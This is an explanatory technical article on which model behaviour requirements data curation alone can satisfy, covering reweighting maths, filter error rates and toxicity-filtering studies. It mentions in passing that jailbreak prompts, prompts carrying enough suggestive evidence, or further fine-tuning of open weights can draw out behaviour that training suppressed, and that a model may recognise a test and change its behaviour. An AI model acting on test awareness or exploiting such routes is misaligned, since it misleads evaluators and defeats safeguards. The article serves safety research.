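# Which behavioural requirements can be met by data curation alone

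## Data curation, post-training and controls at run time

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it a piece at a time. Developers don't write its behaviour down as rules. They influence it by training the network on an enormous body of text, training it further on narrower material, and adding software that checks what goes in and what comes out. Data curation means choosing which documents go into the initial training text, in what proportions and in what form. People want a model to meet many different requirements, such as not insulting its users, not knowing how to make a pathogen, and refusing to help a thief. There is no reason to expect data curation to work equally well for all of them.

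Data curation has a practical advantage when it can stop an unwanted ability from forming, because the ability is then not there for an adversary to draw out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that safeguards added after the first stage of training leave the ability inside the model. An adversary can then draw it out with a cleverly written prompt, known as a jailbreak, or with some further training.

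### From raw text to a working assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training then adjusts the network's parameters (also called weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes) so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

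$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and the sum runs over every position in every document. A position adds little to the loss if the network gave high probability to the actual next token. The formula does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, or kind sentences from cruel ones. Predicting an insult on a forum lowers the loss just as predicting a line from an encyclopaedia does, and a network that predicts both well has learned to produce both. Image generators are trained with a different formula, but they depend on their corpus in the same way.

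Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so developers cannot easily repeat it whenever they want to change the data.

Many developers now add a shorter stage called midtraining. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that has less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *ReMiT* (2026) gives "annealing" as another name. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but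 the data usually shift from general web text towards a smaller, better selection heavy in code, science and worked reasoning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, usually falls almost to zero.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that can use tools. Its two main forms are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce the answers in example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and developers train it towards the attempts that score higher. The score may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Unlike earlier training, reinforcement learning uses text that the model writes during the training itself, so developers have no finished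 corpus to curate.

Inference-time controls constrain a model while it runs. A developer can place standing instructions before the user's message, run a classifier that blocks dangerous questions or answers, or prevent the model from choosing certain tokens. Because these controls do not change the model's parameters, they bind only people who use the model through the developer's own service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without these controls.

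### Five things to do with a document

A developer who wants a politer model has five options for handling a forum page where several people explain how to fix a bicycle brake and one of them, halfway down, insults another.

The bluntest method of data curation is filtering, which removes whole pages, usually selected by a word list or a classifier. Any useful text on those pages is lost too, unless the filter targets smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens. They either keep the unwanted tokens in the network's input but ignore its predictions of them during training, or replace the tokens with a placeholder.

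The developer can also keep the page and reweight it, for instance by showing it to the network once for every two passes over a well-edited repair manual. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that releases open-weight models, describes sorting English web text into twenty tiers by quality, discarding the lower eleven, and repeating the best of what remained up to about twice. Filtering and reweighting were a single decision in this case, because discarding a document amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Developers can reweight whole categories too. Beam's pretraining passed over its code about 2.3 times on average and over its non-English web text only 0.7 times, so some of the non-English text was never used.

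Labelling keeps the whole document and puts a marker in front of unwanted text, such as an insulting line. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), an automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of a training document. Those that reach a threshold get a marker meaning "good" and the rest get one meaning "bad", apart from a random one per cent that go unmarked. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a variant with a much more detailed label, a full written critique placed before the document.

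A developer can rewrite the page to turn the insult into a civil objection and keep the advice. During midtraining, Reflection rewrote technical forum threads as self-contained questions and removed personal and site-specific details, though its aim was to make the text more useful rather than more polite. A developer can also add pages by writing new threads in which cyclists disagree politely, or more often by having a language model write them. Reflection's additions include programming problems that it generated, modelled on existing ones.

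### What "alone" can mean

In the strict sense, data curation alone means giving each existing document a weight of zero or more, which sets how much it counts, and changing nothing else about the training. This definition keeps the mathematics clean, because one can ask exactly which constraints on a model's output are equivalent to a choice of weights. Ignoring the network's predictions of certain tokens during training applies the same idea within a document. Replacing those tokens with a placeholder changes the text, so it counts as rewriting.

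Curation in the wide sense includes labels, rewritten documents and synthetic ones. This makes it far more powerful, perhaps too powerful to be a useful category unless one says what was added. For example, a developer could add a hundred thousand invented transcripts in which an assistant declines to help a burglar. The model would then learn refusal by example during pretraining, but the developer would have moved part of post-training earlier rather than done without it. This is plausible, since *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* lists text in the format of instructions and replies among the usual ingredients of midtraining. Midtraining is a borderline case because adding documents at that stage counts as curation in the wide sense, but the developer also chooses what the model reads last and how strongly it learns from it. A set of weights on documents can't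 express either choice.

Labels raise a separate difficulty, because a model trained on marked text can produce either kind and needs a signal for which one to use. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, generation starts from the "good" marker, and for toxic text and personal data the sampling procedure also sets the probability of both markers to zero so that the model cannot switch partway through. Both steps happen at run time, so conditional pretraining, as this use of labels is called, combines data curation with inference-time control, and anyone who has the parameters can supply the other marker.

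### What a requirement has to say

No one could check a model against the statement "The model must not be toxic" as it stands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda that more than a hundred participants from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, defines a specification as a specific definition of desired system behaviour. A specification needs four parts before anyone can judge whether data curation can meet it.

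A behavioural requirement has to name the behaviour and who or what decides whether it occurred. An automatic classifier may judge toxicity differently from the people insulted. It also matters whether the requirement concerns knowledge or propensity (a model's tendency to act in some way), since a model may be able to write an insult but hardly ever do so.

A behavioural requirement may cover only ordinary users' prompts, or also those of an attacker searching for the one wording that works. The agenda defines robustness as good behaviour under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make the system fail. A model can behave very differently on ordinary prompts and on an attacker's. For example, a model that never saw a particular insult in training could still copy it from a prompt that asks the model to repeat it.

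If the developer keeps the parameters private and controls all further training, a requirement may need to hold only for the model as released. Once the parameters are public, other people will fine-tune the model for their own purposes, and a few will do so to undo its safeguards.

Finally, the requirement must specify what loss of usefulness is acceptable. A model that never responds would meet a requirement to avoid toxic output, but it would be useless. More often, the loss is partial. Some laboratory protocols serve both medicine and weapons, and removing them from the corpus makes the model a worse assistant for biologists. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable models favours methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" and acknowledges that such precision takes more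 effort.

With these parts in place, the sentence about toxicity splits into several requirements. Write $r(\theta, x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$, given the prompt $x$, replies with text that an agreed judge marks as toxic, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small tolerance. In order of increasing strength:

1. On prompts typical of ordinary use, the average of $r(\theta, x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
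2. For every prompt $x$ that the model can accept, $r(\theta, x) \le \varepsilon$.
3. For every prompt $x$, and for every set of parameters $\theta'$ that someone could reach from $\theta$ by fine-tuning within a stated budget of data and computing, $r(\theta', x) \le \varepsilon$.

Each version has the same side condition, that the released model's scores on an agreed set of other tasks fall by no more than a stated amount. A model that satisfies the third version also satisfies the second, and one that satisfies the second also satisfies the first. The reverse is not true. For example, a model that is reliably toxic on one prompt in a million and harmless on the rest easily satisfies the first version, but anyone who knows that prompt can get toxic output every time.

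The tolerance in the list cannot be zero, because a standard language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, and only a block at run time can reduce it to exactly zero. The third version needs a budget because unlimited fine-tuning can become training a new model from the old one's parameters, and no choice of original data could constrain that.

The versions also differ in how hard they are to check. Testers can estimate the first by sampling prompts, but no sample can settle whether a model meets the second. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that two models can agree on every tested input while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere, and that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour accordingly. They add that results describe the model as it was when tested, so they are a poor guide once someone has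 changed its parameters. Testing therefore supports a claim that curation has met a requirement only for the version tested, and the weakest version is by far the easiest to test.

### How developers combine the methods

Commercial developers seldom need to know what data curation could achieve alone, because they combine it with other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes "defence-in-depth", a strategy of layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does limited damage. The European code takes the same approach, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering, refusal training and continuous monitoring together. Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories include some basic filtering of pretraining data in their safety work.

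For Beam, Reflection filtered sexually explicit and similar material out of the pretraining data, scrubbed sensitive personal information, and removed duplicates, partly to stop the model from memorising passages. It has yet to add filters aimed at individual harms. Reflection trained the model to refuse during post-training. It took a copy of the pretrained model and trained it separately as a safety specialist, in two steps.

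The first step trained the specialist on examples. A model received the company's safety policy along with a request and wrote several candidate answers with their reasoning. A second model removed answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model reworded the remaining answers so that they no longer read like a recital of the policy. The training prompts omitted the policy so that the specialist had to rely on principles it had learned.

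In the second step, Reflection rewarded the specialist for refusing or redirecting harmful tasks and for answering harmless ones. The tasks were single questions, long conversations, jailbreaks and tasks with tools, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Finally, Reflection merged this specialist with a second one, trained for coding and other agentic work, by having a single model learn from both.

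Beam's parameters are public, so Reflection cannot rely on a run-time filter to catch what training missed. Beam's refusals may come from the pretraining corpus as well as the safety specialist. Separating the two effects would require comparing models that differ only in their pretraining data.

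## When a behavioural constraint is the same as reweighting the data

An idealised learner, with unlimited capacity and an unlimited corpus, ends up with the same probability distribution over text whether a preference enters through the pretraining data or through a reward afterwards. No real model has unlimited capacity or data, but the derivation is still useful because each assumption that fails shows a kind of requirement that reweighting cannot meet.

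### A learner that fits its data perfectly

Let $x$ stand for a whole document and $p(x)$ for its share of the corpus. A curator gives each document a weight $w(x) \ge 0$. The learner may choose any probability distribution $q$ over documents, and it chooses the one with the lowest weighted loss:

$$L_w(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\log q(x)$$

Write $Z = \sum_x p(x)w(x)$ for the average weight and $p_w(x) = w(x)p(x)/Z$ for the corpus after weighting. The loss then splits into two parts:

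$$L_w(q) = Z\,\big[H(p_w) + \mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The first part, the entropy of the weighted corpus, does not depend on $q$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_x a(x)\log\frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best choice of $q$ is therefore $p_w$, which is proportional to $w(x)p(x)$. Doubling every weight does not change $p_w$, because dividing by $Z$ cancels the common factor.

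A filter gives every document a weight of 1 or 0. $Z$ is then the fraction of documents kept, and $p_w(x)$ is the conditional probability of $x$ given that the filter kept it.

### Reward training aims at the same distribution

Now leave the corpus alone, let the learner fit $p$, and train the resulting base model by reinforcement learning. Each text earns a reward $r(x)$. If reward were all that counted, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for departing from the base model, with a coefficient $\beta > 0$ that sets its strength:

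$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Collecting the terms gives

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*), \qquad p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is highest when $q = p^*$. Comparing $p^*$ with $p_w$, the two coincide when $w(x) = e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Every reward corresponds to a set of weights on documents, and every set of positive weights corresponds to a reward, $r(x) = \beta\log w(x)$.

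Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The trained model approximates that posterior. For a yes-or-no preference, such as their example of a chatbot that must never swear, the factor is zero for texts with a curse and one for all others, so it acts as a filter. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats fine-tuning and pretraining with preferences as two ways of conditioning a model on the same evidence, though weighting by reward was not the best pretraining method.

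The same algebra shows which constraints amount to reweighting. Take any yes-or-no check on a text and demand that a share $\mu$ of the model's output pass it. Many distributions satisfy the demand. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the one closest to the base model multiplies the probability of every passing text by a common factor, relative to the failing ones, and leaves the odds within each group as they were. If $A_1$ is the share of the base model's output that passes and $A_0 = 1 - A_1$ the share that fails, the factor is

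$$w = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{A_0}{A_1}$$

A requirement that at least a given share of text have some property can be met by reweighting the data in a way that changes the model as little as possible. As the required share $\mu$ approaches 1, the weighting factor grows without limit and the distribution approaches that of a perfect filter.

People use a language model by giving it a prompt, so what matters in practice is how it answers each one. Split the document into a prompt $c$ and an answer $y$. Dividing the weighted probability of the pair by the weighted probability of the prompt gives

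$$q(y\mid c) = \frac{p(y\mid c)\,w(c,y)}{Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_y p(y\mid c)\,w(c,y)$$

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimum for reward training one prompt at a time and gets the same expression, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of $w$. Reweighting and reward training differ only in how often each prompt appears. Reweighting a corpus multiplies a prompt's share by $Z(c)/Z$, so prompts that mostly attract bad answers become rarer, while in reward training the developer chooses the prompts. A perfect learner's answer to a prompt does not depend on how common the prompt is, as long as it occurs.

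Language models produce text one token at a time, and the weights carry through to that level too. Let $s$ be the text so far, and let $V(s)$ be the average final weight of the documents that begin with $s$. The weighted probability of the beginning $s$ is $p(s)V(s)/Z$. Dividing the value for $s$ followed by a token $a$ by the value for $s$ alone gives

$$q(a\mid s) = p(a\mid s)\,\frac{V(sa)}{V(s)}$$

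With a filter, $V(s)$ is the chance that a document beginning with $s$ survives. Suppose 90 per cent of documents that begin "Thanks for" survive a filter for insults, but only 30 per cent of those that begin "Thanks for nothing" do. After "Thanks for", the ideal learner then gives the harmless word "nothing" 30/90, or a third, of its former probability. A run-time block on a list of swear words would leave that probability unchanged, because it acts only when a swear word is the next candidate. Bayes' rule gives the same ratio for updating a token's probability on learning, partway through a document, that the document will be kept. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind in reward training, comparing a token's probability when the model has extra information with its probability without it, and interprets the result as a step-by-step update of belief.

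### Forty continuations of one prompt

Suppose a corpus contains 40 different continuations of one prompt, a request for a taunt to send to a classmate. Someone replies rudely in 30 of them, changes the subject in 8, and refuses in 2. A model that fits this corpus perfectly refuses the request 5 per cent of the time.

Filtering out the 30 rude replies leaves ten documents, two of them refusals, so the model now refuses 20 per cent of the time. If the requirement is refusal in 95 per cent of cases, the curator also has to give the two refusals more weight. Dymetman's formula gives the factor as $\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 19\times 4 = 76$. The two refusals then weigh 152 and the eight neutral replies weigh 8, so refusals make up 152 out of 160, or 95 per cent. Without the filter, the factor would be 361.

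The ideal learner handles a weight of 76 without difficulty, but for a real network that weight means reading the same two documents 76 times each. By a standard measure, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, these ten documents are worth 2.2 equally weighted ones, and nearly all the evidence about how to respond comes from two people's wording.

Networks that see a text this often tend to memorise it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, invented biographies and test questions into pretraining corpora at rates from 1 to 256 copies. With 16 copies, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied missing personal details with close to 100 per cent accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Repeating test questions raised scores on those questions but mostly did not raise scores on other questions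 from the same test, and on one test it lowered them. By analogy, a model may memorise two repeated refusals without learning to refuse other requests, although the analogy is imperfect because declining a request is a simpler pattern than the answers to a knowledge test. At the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens showed weaker memorisation, and commercial corpora are far larger still.

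A single weight would not work for all prompts, either. If one continuation in a thousand is a refusal and the rest are neutral, weighting refusals by a factor of 76 produces a refusal only about 7 per cent of the time. The curator would need a different weight for each prompt, and would have to count that prompt's continuations in the data to set it.

Post-training gets around the shortage because the model writes new answers for a judge to score. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) notes that for a yes-or-no check, the normaliser $Z(c)$ is the share of the base model's answers that pass. It therefore determines how many samples the developer needs. At 20 per cent, a thousand new refusals take about 5,000 samples, and at 5 per cent they take about 20,000. These refusals will vary in wording, the developer can request them on any prompt, and each one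 takes fewer samples as training raises the refusal rate. The sampling takes little compute compared with another pretraining run. Both this method and weighting the corpus require a judge that can recognise a good refusal.

### Where the equivalence fails

Reweighting cannot add a behaviour that the corpus lacks. If no document shows the behaviour, then $p(x) = 0$ for any document $x$ that would show it, and $w(x)p(x) = 0$ for every finite weight. The ideal reward optimum has the same limit, since it multiplies $p(x)$ by $e^{r/\beta}$. Fan's derivation accordingly assumes that the base model gives some probability to every output the trained model might produce.

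A real base model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so the success of reward training depends in practice on how small that probability is. Raising an answer that appears once in a million samples to 95 per cent requires upweighting it by a factor of about 19 million, and the developer should expect to draw a million samples before seeing it once. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, on a simple constructed task, reward training succeeds if the base model picks the right step often enough and can otherwise settle permanently on a poor solution.

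Measurements on larger models also show that reward training mostly rearranges existing preferences. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that even at the tenth of positions where base and trained models disagreed most, between 89.3 and 99.4 per cent of the trained model's first choices were among the base model's top three. There were exceptions at the start of an answer. In models trained to follow instructions, the most likely opening token on competition mathematics problems had a median rank of 14.5 or 18 in the base model, with average probabilities of 1.9 and 0.4 per cent. Reward can thus make a rare behaviour dominant. *Neural Thickets* (2026) likewise describes post-training as selecting skills already latent in the pretrained model. To get a behaviour that is missing altogether, a developer has to write or generate examples of it, which changes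 $p$ rather than $w$.

The equivalence also assumes that the relevant property can be determined from the text. A weight is a function of the document, so two word-for-word identical documents get the same weight even if one author was lying and the other was honestly mistaken. Even if the curator knows the hidden fact $h$ and weights by it, the model is trained only on the text, so it learns $p(x)$ multiplied by the average of $w(x,h)$ over the hidden facts that could lie behind $x$, and the averaging removes the distinction. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare a pretraining corpus to a camera. One can condition a model on the camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there. Extra information, such as a page's web address, reduces the problem, but it is also only an observation and may have been faked. This limit applies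 to requirements about what the model itself knows or who is asking.

Filters create a different problem when they remove the prompt along with the answer. If every reply to the request for a taunt had been rude, the filter would have dropped all 40 documents, making $Z(c) = 0$ and the formula for $q(y\mid c)$ zero divided by zero. The weighted corpus would then contain no information about how to answer, so a learner could give any answer without raising its loss. The same problem occurs with one kind of token filtering, which keeps the request in the text but excludes the reply from the loss.

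The model's response to such a prompt depends on how it generalises from the remaining prompts, and it may generalise towards helping. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that if all we know about a model is that it was trained to predict, its behaviour outside the training distribution could be anything. Reward training avoids this gap because the developer can give the base model the missing prompt and score whatever reply it produces.

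Finally, real networks do not fit the ideal distribution, so it matters that the two derivations above minimise different divergences. Training on weighted data minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,q)$, which heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything in the data. Reward training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, which penalises it for producing what the target excludes. A perfect learner brings both to zero, but a limited one has to compromise. According to Kruszewski and colleagues, training on data tends to cover all the good text and let some bad text through, while reward training concentrates on part of the good text and neglects the rest.

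Dymetman worked out a case small enough to compute in full. Texts are three tokens long, drawn from a three-token vocabulary, and a text passes the check if its first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35 per cent of the time. He then restricted the learner to models that predict each token from only the previous one, so they cannot use the first token when predicting the third.

A perfect filter on the training data does not guarantee a model that always passes the filter. Among models that can look back only one token, the one that best fits a perfectly filtered distribution by the pretraining criterion passes only about 39 per cent of the time. Reward training brings the same restricted model close to 100 per cent, but at high reward strength the model puts over 99 per cent of its probability on just one of the nine valid texts. Modern language models can look back much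 further, so their shortfall will be smaller. However, Dymetman notes that researchers suspect even a check for one particular word can produce a filtered distribution that these models cannot match.

Shared parameters add another distortion. In the ideal case each prompt's answer distribution is independent of the others, but a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a small network to multiply single digits, using a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. The ideal formula predicts that the wrong share of accepted answers stays at the base model's 12.8 per cent. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one of the 64 problems, the share fell to 2.5 per cent, because training on the other problems made that answer less likely. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share ended at 16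 per cent on average, with wide variation between runs. In a control model with separate parameters for each problem, the share did not depend on how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. The size of the training steps affected whether the share ended above or below the base rate, but at every step size for which training was stable, the share was higher when wrong answers were accepted on more problems.

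This experiment concerns rewards, but pretraining shares parameters across documents in the same way. Reweighting one document also changes the model's behaviour on others, which the formula for $p_w$ leaves out. This can help or hurt a curator. It helps if, for example, a few good refusals spread to new requests, as they may.

Weights can lose their effect as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights affected predictions early in training, but after enough passes over the data the classifiers made much the same predictions whatever the weights. A network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to trade one off against another. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the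 role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained this loss of effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced it on images.

Language models are less exposed to this, because the same opening words have many real continuations and no network can predict them all with certainty. Most pretraining also makes only a few passes over the text. Even so, the gains from reweighting can be small. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports reweighting synthetic pretraining tasks to imitate a distribution known to work better. This helped slightly on one family of tasks, mostly when the test tasks were far from the training tasks, and had negligible benefit on the other. Order also matters, though the ideal formula doesn't account for it. Wei and colleagues found that their model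 had forgotten texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread throughout.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

The discussion so far assumes a filter that makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that 1.2 per cent of documents are bad, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them but also discards 5 per cent of the good ones. Of every 100,000 documents, 1,200 are bad, and 60 of those get through. Of the 98,800 good ones, 4,940 are lost and 93,860 remain. The bad share is now 60 out of 93,920, or about 0.064 per cent, roughly a nineteenth of what it was.

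By the standard of an average, this is a great improvement. To see what it does for a single prompt, treat the model as a mixture of two writers. One writes like the bad documents and has probability $\alpha$, and the other writes like the good ones. A prompt $c$ is evidence about which of them is at work, and Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid c)}{P(\text{good}\mid c)} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P(c\mid \text{bad})}{P(c\mid \text{good})}$$

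The filter divided the first factor by 19, the ratio of the share of good documents it kept (0.95) to the share of bad ones it kept (0.05). A prompt that is 19 times as likely to occur in a bad document as in a good one cancels this. A factor of 19 is about 4.2 bits of evidence ($\log_2 19$), where one bit doubles the odds. A few suggestive words can supply that much, and the opening of a hostile forum post could easily supply more.

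| Evidence in the prompt | Bad continuations, unfiltered | Bad continuations, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.064% |
| 5 bits | 28% | 2.0% |
| 10 bits | 93% | 40% |
| 15 bits | 99.7% | 95% |

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if a model is a mixture that includes a badly behaved part, and that part differs enough from the rest, then some prompt brings it out however small its share $\alpha$. The prompt length their proof requires grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds a fixed amount to the length.

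The mixture model is crude, and it can either underestimate or overestimate the effect of filtering. It assumes that the bad writer stays fully competent however few bad documents remain. That is plausible for rudeness, which a network can learn from mild examples, but much less so for a long technical procedure that it has seen once or never. Filtering can therefore be more effective at removing knowledge than the 4.2 bits imply. The model can also overestimate the effect, because the 60 documents that slip through are unlikely to be typical. A word list misses insults that avoid the listed words, so the remaining documents are mostly in a style that the filter's author did not foresee, and an attacker can write prompts in that style.

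If prompts arrive with the frequencies they have in the filtered corpus, the average of $P(\text{bad}\mid c)$ is $\alpha$, however suggestive individual prompts may be. A curator can therefore meet a requirement on that average by reducing $\alpha$ below the tolerance, and each improvement in the classifier lowers the average proportionally. Ordinary users' prompts differ from the corpus, but the average stays low unless they lean strongly towards the bad documents. A requirement on every prompt depends instead on the most suggestive prompt anyone can write. If $\alpha$ is above zero, a prompt with enough evidence for the bad writer can still make $P(\text{bad}\mid c)$ high. Only $\alpha = 0$ would remove the bad writer from the mixture, and a classifier that misses even one bad document in a thousand does not achieve that.

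## Making text less toxic

In theory, filtering should be able to meet a requirement that limits the average toxicity of a model's responses to ordinary prompts. Researchers have tested this by pretraining similar models on filtered and unfiltered text and comparing what the models write.

Most of these studies measure toxicity with the Perspective API, a service from Jigsaw and Google trained on people's ratings of online comments. It defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone would probably leave the discussion. A score of 0.7 means an estimated 70% chance that a reader would call the text toxic; it doesn't measure severity. A standard test, RealToxicityPrompts, gives a model the openings of English web texts, some of them toxic, and scores its continuations. Because the service changes over time, toxicity scores are comparable only within a study. Saglam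 and Kalogerias (2026) therefore reran every older method they compared in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* instead of reusing published scores.

### Filtering by viewpoint

Word lists are the simplest filters. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining still relies on simple rules that drop particular web addresses or explicit profanity, and these remove only a small amount of harmful content. Word lists also delete pages that quote a slur to condemn it.

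Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to filter by viewpoint instead. They wrote short statements of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, called trigger phrases, such as "Antifa is anti-American". They appended each phrase to an excerpt from the start of every document. A language model trained on the unfiltered text then computed how probable the phrase was as a continuation. If the phrase fits naturally, the document probably expresses similar views. Writing $t$ for a trigger phrase and $d$ for the excerpt, they removed a document when

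$$\max_t \log p(t \mid d) > -4$$

They applied a word list first, and the final corpus was 3.7 per cent smaller than the original. They then trained models with 355 million parameters on each version. In the table, LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training text | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity, One Billion Word Benchmark |
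|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 67.99% | 41.26 |
| Word list only | 0.88 | 62.19% | 46.68 |
| Word list and trigger phrases | 0.78 | 67.54% | 43.49 |
| Word list only, then fine-tuned on trigger-filtered text | 0.80 | 61.89% | 47.65 |

Adding trigger phrases to the word list lowered toxicity three times as much as the word list alone and reduced language ability much less. Oddly, the second filter reversed most of the loss of ability caused by the first. Luck probably doesn't explain this, because five models trained with different sets of trigger phrases all scored between 67 and 69 per cent on LAMBADA, but the word-list figure comes from a single model. Further training on cleaner text reduced toxicity almost as much as training from scratch (last row), but did not restore the lost ability.

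The filter was imprecise. Eleven people at Cohere, where the researchers worked, labelled samples of the text. They judged 83 per cent of the documents marked for removal harmless and 9.43 per cent harmful, compared with 0.66 per cent harmful among those marked to keep. The harmless pages that the filter removed included a newspaper's rules for reader comments, which asked people to be civil.

Ngo and colleagues suspected that filtered models scored worse partly because the benchmarks contain hateful text. About 2.3 per cent of the One Billion Word test examples include a word from the list. But when they removed such examples and retested two smaller models, the filtered model was still behind by about as much, so its disadvantage was not limited to text containing the listed words.

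### What a biased classifier removes

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used the Perspective score itself as a filter. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large public collection of English web pages that its creators had already cleaned with a word list. They then trained three more models on C4, each after removing every document that scored above a different threshold: 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The 0.05 threshold is so strict that it removes a document scoring 0.06, which is 94 per cent likely to be harmless by the classifier's estimate.

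The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 (85% of documents kept) | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Threshold 0.1 (57% kept) | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 (22% kept) | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Standard C4 with output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
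| Threshold 0.05 with output filter | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Without a prompt, all 25 texts come from the same distribution, so the shares can be converted into rates for a single text. About 0.7 per cent of the standard model's texts were toxic, compared with about 0.16 per cent for the most strictly filtered model. That is a large improvement if the requirement concerns the average rate. Toxic prompts still elicited toxic text, as one would expect if a prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model should continue. The output filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated clean enough. It reduced toxicity more than the strictest data filter on every kind of prompt, and it required no retraining.

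Strict filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its loss to about the level of an unfiltered model a third its size. Loss increased by 34 per cent on the most toxic documents, which is largely the filter's purpose, but also by 7 per cent on the least toxic ones.

Filtering reduced performance on harmless text unevenly. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. The standard model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans, yet filtering reduced performance most on the sentences about Hispanic Americans. It also reduced performance more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. African-American English was already scarce, at 0.07 per cent of C4's documents.

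In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace this kind of damage to the labels used to train toxicity classifiers. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much abuse is aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in comments that raters correctly mark as toxic. A classifier trained on these labels treats both the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity.

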